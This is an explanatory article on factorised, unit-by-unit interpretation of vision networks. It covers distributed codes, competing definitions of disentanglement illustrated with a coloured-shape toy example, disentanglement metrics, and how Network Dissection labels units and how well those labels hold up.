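# Reading a vision network unit by unit: disentangled semantics and factorised interpretation

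## Units, directions and concepts in a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and computes something from it, most often a label such as "bedroom" or "dog". It does this in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The first layer receives the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and the last gives a score for every label. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in between. They depend on the network's weights, which a training program adjusts a little at a time until the labels are mostly right.

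People have often tried to find out what a vision network's hidden layers represent in the most direct way, by splitting a layer into its smallest pieces, finding which concept each piece responds to, and combining the answers. A concept here is any property of an image that people can name or recognise, such as a colour, texture, part, object or scene. An account of a whole layer built this way is a factorised interpretation. The approach works best if the layer's semantics are disentangled, meaning that different pieces carry different concepts. What counts as a piece depends on how the layer works.

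### What a layer puts out

Most of the founding experiments used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network lays a filter over one spot of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and moves to the next spot. Because the weights are the same at every spot, a filter that gives a high sum for a vertical edge does so wherever the edge appears in the image. The network then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), to each sum x, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many layers also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

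Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its activation map, with high values where the filter matched the input well. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to an image of 224 by 224 pixels and, after pooling, produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers. The stacked maps form a block, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures as a cube. Two of its axes give the position, and the third gives the channel, which identifies the filter that produced the number.

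There are several ways to slice this cube. One whole map is a channel, and a channel is what most of this literature means by a unit. A core drilled through all the maps at a single position gives one number per unit, and this list is the activation vector at that position. The smallest piece is a single cell, one filter at one position. The choice changes the count a great deal. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list 256 units for the fifth convolutional layer of their networks, each with a map of 13 by 13, which makes 43,264 cells. (Their networks end in layers without maps, where a unit is one neuron with one number.)

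A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector by a linear projection, which is again a set of weighted sums. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), the model also adds information about each patch's position and one extra vector, the classification token. Later layers mix and transform these vectors. A common size is 197 vectors (196 patches and the token) with 768 entries each. The nearest equivalent to a channel, though only a loose one, is one of the 768 entries followed across all the patches. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that a vision transformer has no canonical neuron axis, and treats every entry of every vector as a separate candidate unit, for a total of more than 150,000.

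In either design, an activation vector with N entries is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each of the N units. A direction in this space gives each unit a weight, and the response along that direction is the weighted sum of the units' activations. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) writes the response to an image x along a direction u as f(x)·u, where f(x) is the activation vector. A single unit is a direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others.

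Three units are enough to see why anyone would bother with the general case. The numbers here are invented:

| Image patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Direction with weights (+1, +1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 + 4 − 0 = 8 |
| Car | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 + 0 − 4 = 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 4 = 0 |

Unit 1 gives the same value for a cat and a car, unit 2 the same for a cat and a horse, and unit 3 the same for a car and a horse. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would find three confusing detectors. Yet the weighted sum in the last column responds only to the cat, and the weights (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1) give sums that respond only to the car and only to the horse. The layer therefore represents all three concepts, each along a direction that combines the three units rather than along the axis of a single unit.

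### Local and distributed codes

The toy layer uses a distributed representation, as described in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). Each thing corresponds to a pattern over several units, and each unit is part of the patterns for several things. A local representation, or local code, instead uses one unit per thing, such as unit 1 for cats, unit 2 for cars and unit 3 for horses.

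A local code is much easier to read than a distributed one. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, collects definitions of the two kinds of code in which this point recurs. Thorpe, for example, writes that under distributed coding "individual units cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units". Hinton and his co-authors also granted local codes this advantage, since a unit with a single job helps the theorist work out what the parts of the network stand for. But they warned that if the network's behaviour really depends on the whole pattern of influences among the units, labelled parts can give an illusion of understanding.

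A distributed code can represent more concepts than a local code with the same number of units. Roy gives the standard argument that n units that are either on or off can represent n concepts in a local code and 2ⁿ in a distributed code, because they can form 2ⁿ patterns. For ten units, this is 10 against 1,024. Roy himself thinks that the brain uses local codes, and regards this efficiency as a possible weakness. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made a similar count for learned representations in *Representation Learning*. A method that sorts every input into exactly one cluster needs on the order of N parameters to distinguish N regions of the input. A distributed code with the same number of parameters can distinguish up to about 2ᵏ regions, where k is the number of nonzero entries.

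Hinton and colleagues also worked out a case in which making each unit less specific makes the whole code more accurate. In this case, each unit is on whenever a feature falls inside its own round zone, and the zones overlap. The pattern of active units changes whenever the feature crosses the edge of a zone, so the code's accuracy depends on how many edges the feature crosses as it moves. For n units with zones of radius r, and a feature with k adjustable properties (position, orientation and so on), the accuracy grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹. With six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. It also makes the units harder to interpret singly, because each one responds to a wider range of features.

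This gain depends on few features being present at once, though. Suppose the three toy units can only be on or off. A cat switches on units 1 and 2, a car units 1 and 3, and a horse units 2 and 3. A picture of a cat beside a car then switches on all three units, and so does a picture of a cat beside a horse. So 2ⁿ, the number of possible patterns, overstates how many things a layer can distinguish in an ordinary cluttered photograph. Graded activations help, as does sparsity, meaning that most concepts are absent from most images. Klindt and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that networks use this to store more features than they have units, an arrangement known as superposition.

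Whether a layer's code is local or distributed also depends on which concepts are considered. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, a distributed representation is a many-to-many relation between two lists, such as concepts and neurons, and each neuron must represent something. A unit that responds only to beds belongs to a local code for objects. The same unit is part of a distributed code for scenes, as Zhou and colleagues observed, because several kinds of room contain a bed and a bedroom also contains other things.

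### Where unit-by-unit reading came from

The practice of interpreting single units comes from neuroscience and predates artificial vision networks. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his associates reported that each of five classes of cell in the frog's retina responded to its own specific pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that he and his fellow physiologist Keffer Hartline were both sceptical at first, though both had worked on those cells. Barlow later changed his mind, and in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) he proposed five "speculative dogmas", now known as the single-neuron doctrine. According to these dogmas, the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. They also hold that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons,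 each representing a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its "trigger feature" is present.

That falls well short of one neuron per percept, an extreme version known as the "grandmother cell". *The Value of Failure in Science* says it began as a joke that Lettvin told students in 1969, about a fictional neurosurgeon who removes the cells that encode a patient's mother and, pleased with the result, moves on to grandmothers. An obvious objection is that having a cell for each object limits the number of objects that can be encoded, as *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* notes, whereas a distributed code has no such limit but needs a further stage to read it out. The milder doctrine also faces counterexamples. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in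 the era of population-level approaches* describes neurons in the motor system whose activity follows the speed and trajectory of a movement as well as muscle force, so no single variable sums up what they do.

Convolutional networks grew partly out of this picture of the visual system, with simple features in the early stages and whole objects in the late ones, and the experimenter's method carried over with hardly a change. A physiologist shows an animal many stimuli and notes which ones make a cell fire fastest. A network researcher runs a large set of images through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate a chosen unit, and looks at the top of the list. These are the unit's maximally activating images. (A convolutional unit has a whole map of values for each image, so one first has to boil the map down to one number, for instance its maximum or its average.)

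Zeiler and Fergus did this with the nine strongest activations of each map they examined. They also projected each activation back through the layers to the pixels to see which structure in the image had caused it. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs, in the fifth. The top images for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common until the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects. From the images alone, an observer could easily have called the unit meaningless or mislabelled it. With or without projections, someone has to judge what the pictures share. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identifies this subjectivity as a major limitation, especially because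 the people judging are usually the inventors of the method.

Zhou and colleagues paid workers to identify what units in two networks responded to. The networks had the same design, but one had learned to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 object categories and the other to sort 2.4 million images into 205 kinds of scene. To find the part of an image that activated a unit, the researchers covered 11-by-11-pixel squares in about 5,000 different places and recorded how much the activation changed each time. For each unit, the workers saw the regions that mattered most in the 60 images that activated it most strongly. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a material, a surface, a part, an object or a scene. In every layer, about 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three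 quarters of their images.

Surprisingly, 141 of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer were object detectors, more than in the network trained on objects, even though the scene network had been given no object labels. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This looks much like Barlow's picture, in which a unit represents something at about the level of a word.

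This is weaker support for one unit per concept than it first appears. Each of the six lamp units responded most strongly to a different type of lamp, so no single unit represented "lamp" in the ordinary sense. The other 115 units detected no objects, and the researchers could not rule out that the network combined its object detectors with some other representation, perhaps of textures or parts. The workers also saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so it is unclear what a moderate activation means. Later work, beginning with a method called Network Dissection, automated the labelling, which made it possible to study these questions in many more networks.

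### Counting the descriptions

Reading units one at a time is attractive because it requires few descriptions. A layer with 256 units needs 256, which a few paid workers can write by looking at 60 images per unit. Describing every pair would take 32,640 descriptions, and every triple more than 2.7 million. If each unit could only be on or off, the layer would have 2²⁵⁶ joint patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. A trained network surely produces only a small fraction of these on real images, but that is still far too many to go through by hand, and nobody knows in advance which patterns will occur.

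*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found that the hundreds of channels in a layer can overwhelm people, and that the tens of thousands of single cells are too many. A person can still read 256 descriptions in an afternoon, but they give an account of the layer only if the meaning of a pattern across units follows from the meanings of the units in it.

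## What it means for an interpretation to factorise across units

Reading a layer unit by unit gives a factorised interpretation, which is a list of rules, one for each unit. Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of unit i on an image x. The rule mᵢ turns aᵢ(x), and no other unit's activation, into a statement about the image, such as "there is a lamp in it". The resulting description of the image consists of the statements m₁(a₁(x)), m₂(a₂(x)) and so on, one for each of the layer's N units, with nothing added about pairs or larger groups of units.

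The claim is that if the semantics of images are disentangled across a layer's units, then someone who has interpreted each unit has interpreted the representation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) make a more cautious suggestion that when a representation is partly disentangled, one way to understand the network is to detect the disentangled structure and "simply read out the separated factors".

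Whether the if-clause holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks. Bau et al. (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, say that their method relies on disentangled, interpretable units emerging during training. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, treats a local code as a hypothesis and notes that many neurons seem to have no clear concept. The step from the if-clause to the then-clause also needs checking, because researchers use "disentangled" in several senses, and the conditional is false in at least one of them, as a very small example shows.

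### Four codes for a coloured shape

Suppose that every image shows a single shape, which is red (c = +1) or blue (c = −1), and a square (s = +1) or a circle (s = −1). All four combinations are equally common, so c and s are independent, and each amounts to one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. A layer could represent these images in any of the following ways:

- The separate code has two units, c and s.
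- The rotated code has two units, (c − s)/√2 and (c + s)/√2. It is the separate code turned by 45 degrees.
- The product code has two units, c and c·s.
- The combination code has four units, one for each combination. Each is 1 when its combination appears and 0 otherwise.

All four codes keep both bits, so anyone who can see all the units can work out the colour and the shape. The codes differ in how much can be learned from a single unit. The table reports this as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about an attribute.

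| Unit | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Bits about colour | Bits about shape | Bits about the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (separate and product codes) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s (separate code) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (c − s)/√2 (rotated code) | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (c + s)/√2 (rotated code) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
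| c·s (product code) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red-square unit (combination code) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The half bits arise because (c − s)/√2 is zero for half of the images. For those, red and blue are equally likely, and for the other half the colour is certain, so the average uncertainty falls from 1 bit to ½ × 1 = 0.5 bit. The red-square unit is on for a quarter of the images, and for those the colour is certain. When it is off, one red combination and two blue ones remain, which leaves 0.918 bit of uncertainty. The unit therefore gives 1 − ¾ × 0.918 = 0.31 bit about colour. The product c·s gives one bit about the pair but none about colour or shape alone. For example, it equals +1 for both red squares and blue circles, which leaves each attribute at fifty-fifty.

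A layer can carry a lot of information in total and still be unreadable. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, treat mutual information as a natural measure of how well a representation predicts a description of the image, but point out that processing cannot increase it, so the raw pixels would always score highest. A factorised reading depends on how the information is divided among the units.

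A unit's maximally activating images would be misleading here. They are all red circles for (c − s)/√2 and all red squares for (c + s)/√2, so the rotated code would appear to consist of two neat detectors. Those labels miss the strongly negative activations, which mark blue squares in the first unit and blue circles in the second, and the zeros, which could come from either of two combinations. The unit c·s would look like a puzzling mixture of red squares and blue circles, though it is the only one of the three that never takes an ambiguous middle value.

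Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, borrows a set of coloured-shape examples from Thorpe and includes a version of the combination code. He notes that a linear probe (a weighted sum of the units, with weights learned from labelled examples) could detect "red" in this code by adding up the units for red things, but he doubts that the code has a "red" feature. An advantage of the code is that it can distinguish a red circle beside a blue square from a red square beside a blue circle. A layer with one unit each for red, blue, circle and square would have all four units on in both cases.

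### Senses of "disentangled"

Bengio and colleagues want to disentangle the factors that explain the data, such as light sources, object shapes and surface materials. Different factors tend to change independently, and only a few change at a time in a sequence of real-world inputs. They are mixed together in the image, where a shadow can look like the edge of an object. Disentangling these factors differs from becoming invariant to some of them. A layer with the single unit s is invariant to colour. It can still sort shapes, but it has lost the colour information. Bengio and colleagues recommend keeping as many factors as possible and separating them, because it is hard to know in advance which ones a later task will need.

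Ridgeway (2016) defines this independence exactly in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*. A representation is factorial if the joint probability of its attributes is the product of their separate probabilities: P(shape, colour) = P(shape)P(colour). With four equally common shapes and four equally common colours, each combination has a probability of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. Ridgeway holds that no other description of such images is as compact, faithful, explicit and interpretable as "shape and colour".

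Compactness and faithfulness don't actually favour that description, though. In the small example, the units of the product code are just as independent as those of the separate code, and there are just as few of them. Let t = c·s, and call it "match". Then s = c·t, so someone who took colour and match as the basic attributes would regard the product code as the separate one and shape as the awkward product. The same trick works on Ridgeway's sixteen images if one numbers the colours and shapes from 0 to 3 and replaces the shape by the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 3. So the case for "shape" has to rest on its being explicit and interpretable, which the probabilities alone cannot establish. (This is a relative of the proof that no method can disentangle factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions.)

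Bau and his co-authors openly rely on human perception. In their view, disentanglement depends on what people perceive as a mixed-up concept, so they define interpretability as the alignment of single units with concepts that people have labelled. The combination code does very well by this standard, because "red square" is a valid concept. Their own example of a fully interpretable code is a local one. But if colour and shape are the factors, the combination code is badly entangled, because colour is spread over all four units.

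*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the same work, gives the two senses together. It describes a disentangled representation as one that aligns its variables with a meaningful factorisation of the problem, "or units that have a semantic interpretation", such as a face, a wheel or the colour green. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) separates the two, listing separability and interpretability as different dimensions of disentanglement, alongside informativeness.

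Physics suggested a third approach to Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They start from symmetry transformations, changes that alter some properties of the world and leave the rest alone. Their example is a small grid on which an object can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour, each without affecting the other two. The full set of transformations forms a group in the mathematical sense, and each kind of change is a subgroup. A representation is disentangled, with respect to a given division into subgroups, if two requirements hold. Transforming the world and then representing it must give the same result as representing it and then applying a matching transformation to the representation: f(g·w) = g·f(w), where w is a state of the world and g a transformation. And the representation must split into subspaces, each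 of which only one subgroup affects. For two subgroups this reads

(g₁, g₂)·(v₁, v₂) = (g₁·v₁, g₂·v₂).

In the coloured-shape example, the two basic transformations are recolouring (c becomes −c) and reshaping (s becomes −s). Recolouring affects both units of the rotated code. But the sum of the two units is √2·c, which only recolouring changes, and the second minus the first is √2·s, which only reshaping changes. So the rotated code has a colour subspace and a shape subspace, at 45 degrees to the unit axes. Higgins and her co-authors explicitly do not require the subspaces to align with the axes, so the code counts as disentangled. But a reader who takes one unit at a time gets only half a bit about each attribute, so the conditional is false in this sense of "disentangled".

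In the product code, recolouring reverses both units, while reshaping reverses only c·s. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) restates a stricter, linear version of the definition, which requires each subgroup to act on its own subspace through invertible matrices. This version excludes the product code because the recolouring and reshaping subgroups both reverse the c·s line. The combination code fails for a related reason, since a weighted sum of its units (red square + blue circle − red circle − blue square) equals c·s.

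However, the product code passes if the basic transformations are "reshape" and "recolour and reshape together", because the first changes only c·s and the second changes only c. Higgins and colleagues foresaw such cases. They assume that the structure of the world makes some divisions natural, that a division mixing colour with position is not one of them, and that an agent could discover the natural ones by acting on the world. They leave how an agent would do this to future work.

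Their definition also shows why a single unit cannot always represent a factor. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result if the order changes, so rotations in three dimensions do not split into three independent factors and all belong in one subspace. Even a position x that wraps around a grid of N squares needs two units, a cosine and a sine of 2πx/N, for movement to be a linear operation.

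### Putting scores on the codes

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, turned the idea into numbers. Their procedure applies where the true factors are known, as with images from a graphics program. They train one predictor per factor to recover it from the code and record how much each unit contributes, which gives a table R with an entry Rᵢⱼ for the importance of unit i in predicting factor j. Dividing each entry by the total of its row gives Pᵢⱼ, a set of shares that add up to 1. The disentanglement score of unit i is

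Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

with logarithms to the base K, the number of factors. H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. A unit that matters for one factor only scores 1, and a unit that matters equally for all of them scores 0. For the layer as a whole, they average the Dᵢ, weighting each unit by its share of all the importance in the table, so that dead units hardly count.

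Completeness asks the opposite question, whether one unit is enough for a factor. Dividing each entry by the total of its column gives shares Qᵢⱼ, and the score of factor j is

Cⱼ = 1 − H(Qⱼ),

now with logarithms to the base N, the number of units. The third score, informativeness, is the error of the predictions.

With linear predictors, the separate code scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness. The rotated code scores 0 for both because each prediction uses the two units equally, even though the predictors recover colour and shape without error. The combination code also scores 0 for both if the predictors spread their weights evenly, even though its units have clean labels. If the four combinations were the factors instead, the combination code would score 1 for both.

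Linear predictors cannot recover shape from the product code. Laina and her co-authors illustrate a similar case with four well-separated clusters of coloured shapes, where a linear probe always identifies one attribute but does no better than chance on the other. Their method, reverse probing, starts from the labels instead. A predictor that can multiply will recover shape from the product code, using both units equally. The unit c·s then contributes only to shape, so its disentanglement score is 1, the maximum, although on its own it gives no information about shape.

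This dependence on the predictor also appears in Eastwood and Williams's experiments on rendered images of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. A code from principal components analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, had an average disentanglement of 0.29 with linear predictors and 0.50 with random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The best code, from an image generator called InfoGAN, scored 0.75 with linear predictors and 0.91 with random forests. Even that code used three variables for the horizontal viewing angle, which is circular, like the grid position in Higgins and colleagues' work. Eastwood and Williams warn that the disentanglement and completeness scores are no longer valid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation.

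*Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) sorts disentanglement scores into two families. One family starts from a table relating units to factors, often by pairwise mutual information, and typically compares the largest entry in a row or column with the second largest. The other requires interventions, in which the experimenter controls a factor and observes the code. In a table of mutual information, the row for the unit c·s contains only zeros, so the unit appears not to respond to any factor, even though recolouring the shapes would change its output every time.

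### What a unit-by-unit reading needs

Higgins and her co-authors note that nearly everyone agrees that a unit should encode no more than one factor, and that people disagree about whether a factor should have only one unit. A factorised reading needs both, and more besides. For a given list of concepts, it needs the following:

1. Meaningful axes: the unit axes differ from other axes in the same space, so that it makes sense to ask what a unit represents.
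2. Sufficiency: a single unit's activation is enough to tell whether its concept is present.
3. Exclusivity: the unit carries no other concept on the list.
4. Context-independence: the same activation has the same meaning whatever the other units' activations are.
5. Separable effects: each unit makes its own contribution to the network's output, and the contributions add up.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a similar list in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but for "features", roughly the properties of the input that a network represents. Their weakest requirement is that a representation be decomposable, meaning that what each feature means does not depend on the values of the others. They regard this as the most important property because it lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads. The stricter requirements are that each feature has its own direction,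 then that there are no more features than the space has room to keep apart, and finally that each direction is a unit axis. Decomposability resembles context-independence, except that it concerns features, which need not be units. The rotated code is decomposable into colour and shape and has a direction for each, and fails only the last requirement, because those directions are not unit axes.

Suppose a layer's output passes straight into a set of weights. One could multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M, then multiply by M⁻¹ just before those weights. The network would give exactly the same answers with different axes, so no set of axes would be the right one to interpret. Applying a ReLU to each unit breaks this symmetry and gives the layer what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis.

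That makes it reasonable to ask about single units, but it does not make any unit sufficient for a concept. In the combination code, the axes are clearly meaningful, yet no single unit is enough to determine whether the shape is red. The six lamp units that Zhou and colleagues found, each with its own type of lamp, are a similar case. One can always make single units sufficient by narrowing the concepts, but this requires more units. Ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 units instead of 20.

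A unit can be sufficient for one concept and also carry another. For example, a unit with activation 2c + s carries a full bit about both colour and shape. Its sign gives the colour, and its size, 3 or 1, gives the shape once the colour is known. Such a unit can sometimes be split, in this case into two units with activations 2c and s, which sum to the original. *DUNE* (2026) describes a method of this kind for trained vision networks. The method collects the cases that activate a unit most strongly and groups them by which units in the preceding layer drove the activation. It then replaces the unit with several new ones, one per group, whose sum reproduces the original activation exactly, so the network still computes the same function. A lack of exclusivity may therefore reflect where people draw the boundaries between units rather than what the network can distinguish.

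Even an exclusive unit's meaning may depend on its neighbours. The unit c·s serves only to convey shape, as its perfect disentanglement score indicates, but an activation of +1 stands for a square if c is +1 and for a circle if c is −1. A unit that was sufficient on every possible image could not depend on context in this way, but nobody can test every possible image. Let k be a third attribute, such as background, that is −1 (unusual) in 2 per cent of images and +1 in the rest. A unit with activation s·k gives 0.86 bit about shape on average and looks like an excellent square detector, but its activation indicates the wrong shape whenever the background is unusual.

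Some evidence suggests that context matters less than one might expect in modern networks, at least for whole objects. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example in which the activation vector for an elephant plus the vector for a pink ball comes close to the vector for an image of both, which is surprising for a highly nonlinear network. But vectors would add up just as well if the code were rotated, so this example doesn't show that individual units can be interpreted separately.

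Even when units have fixed meanings, the effect of one can depend on the values of others. Suppose a layer uses the separate code and the network's task is to give a high score to red squares and blue circles and a low one to the rest. The right score is c·s, which later layers can compute as ReLU(c + s) + ReLU(−c − s) − 1. Changing the shape unit from −1 to +1 raises this score by 2 if the shape is red and lowers it by 2 if it is blue, so the unit's average effect is zero. Someone with a correct label for every unit would know what the layer represents but not how the network uses it. Conversely, units that are not readable alone can make additive contributions. If the network only has to score redness, the two units of the rotated code do so, since c = (first unit + second unit)/√2.

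### When concepts are correlated

Colour and shape have been independent so far, but concepts in photographs rarely are. Ridgeway observes that the formula fails if even one of his sixteen combinations is missing, and that some dependencies, such as the one between facial hair and gender, exist in the world and not just in the sample. Treating those two as independent would make bearded women as common as bearded men. Whether this is a fault depends on what the representation is for. A program that generates typical faces should reflect that a certain person usually wears a certain style of glasses, but one that controls entry to a building should not accept an impostor wearing the same style.

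None of the five conditions requires the concepts to be independent, but correlation makes exclusivity much harder to measure. Suppose 90 per cent of red shapes are squares and 90 per cent of blue shapes are circles. Unit c in the separate code still responds only to colour, but it now carries 0.53 bit of information about shape, slightly more than a unit of the rotated code carried when colour and shape were independent. Similarly, to the extent that grass is green, any good grass detector will carry information about green, and any good green detector will carry information about grass.

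Requiring the units to be independent would make matters worse. With these proportions, c and s are correlated, but c and c·s are exactly independent, because colour matches shape 90 per cent of the time for either colour. A method that searched only for independent units would therefore select the product code, in which neither unit responds to shape alone. In such data, only the uncommon images, blue squares and red circles, distinguish a colour unit from a shape unit, and each kind makes up only 5 per cent of the total. An experimenter who can edit images can instead recolour a square and see which unit changes.

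## How a single unit is given a label, and how well labels fit

A factorised reading needs a label for every unit, and paying people to write them soon becomes expensive. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, has roughly 7,000 units. Network Dissection avoids this cost by using images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. It evaluates each unit as if it were meant to outline one of these concepts, and labels the unit with the concept it outlines best.

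### Scoring a unit against 1,197 concepts

The images come from Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues merged from five older collections. Annotators had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, and a program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* puts the total at 1,197 concepts and lists 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (Those numbers add up to 1,376, presumably because some words fall into more than one category.)

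For a unit k, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the maps: P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values.
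4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. These pixels are the unit's mask for that image, M(x).
5. Compare the masks with the pixels L(x) that carry a concept's label, for each concept in turn.

The comparison uses the intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that the mask and the label share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers, with both totals taken over the dataset:

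IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums include only images with labels in the concept's category. Otherwise, a lamp detector's response to a lamp in a photograph without object labels would count as an error.

Suppose the dataset had only three images, with these invented pixel counts for one unit and the concept "lamp":

| Image | Labelled "lamp" | In the unit's mask | In both | In at least one |
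|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a lamp | 1,200 | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Street with a bright window | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Office with a lamp the unit misses | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,200 | 1,200 | 600 | 2,800 |

The IoU is 600/2,800, or about 0.21. The false alarm in the street and the missed lamp in the office both lower it because they add pixels to the denominator but not to the numerator.

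A unit counts as a detector if its IoU for some concept exceeds 0.04, and the concept with the highest IoU becomes its label. Bau and colleagues then summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that label at least one unit, so six lamp units count as one unique detector.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a concept covers as many pixels as the unit's mask does, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8 per cent of the mask lies on the concept, compared with the 0.5 per cent expected from an unrelated unit. Among the best detectors, some bus and aeroplane units in the deeper networks score above 0.25, which under the same assumption puts at least 40 per cent of the mask on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

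The fixed size of the mask also favours some concepts over others. If a concept covers 12.5 per cent of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5 per cent, even a mask lying entirely on the concept scores only 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, which is the threshold for a detector. No unit could qualify as a detector of a more widespread concept, however reliably it responded. This matters most for colours, because every pixel in the dataset is given one of only eleven colour names, so each colour covers an average of 9 per cent of the pixels.

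### Asking people whether the labels fit

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used a scene network whose units people had already described for an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues. It uses the design of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. Raters saw a phrase and 15 images in which the regions that most strongly activated a unit were highlighted. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of those regions. Each phrase came from either people or Network Dissection, and the raters didn't know which.

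| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages apply only to the units in the second column. In the fifth layer, 71 per cent of 194 units is about 138, or 54 per cent of the layer. Nobody rated labels for the other 62 units, for which people had found no valid description.

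In the fifth layer, raters accepted the method's labels for 75 per cent of object units but only 39 per cent of texture units, whereas they accepted human labels for 96 per cent of texture units. Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units in the first layer. For one fourth-layer unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a photograph of a crosswalk, but only "horizontal lines" implies that the unit would also respond to a window blind.

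### Which networks have more detectors

ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that depth helps. But these layers also have different numbers of units, and VGG ranks first when *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* divides the number of detectors by the number of units.

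Width also affects the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the layers after it with a simple average over positions. The new network had many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added no significant number of new concepts. Perhaps AlexNet could not separate any more concepts, or recognising scenes did not require more.

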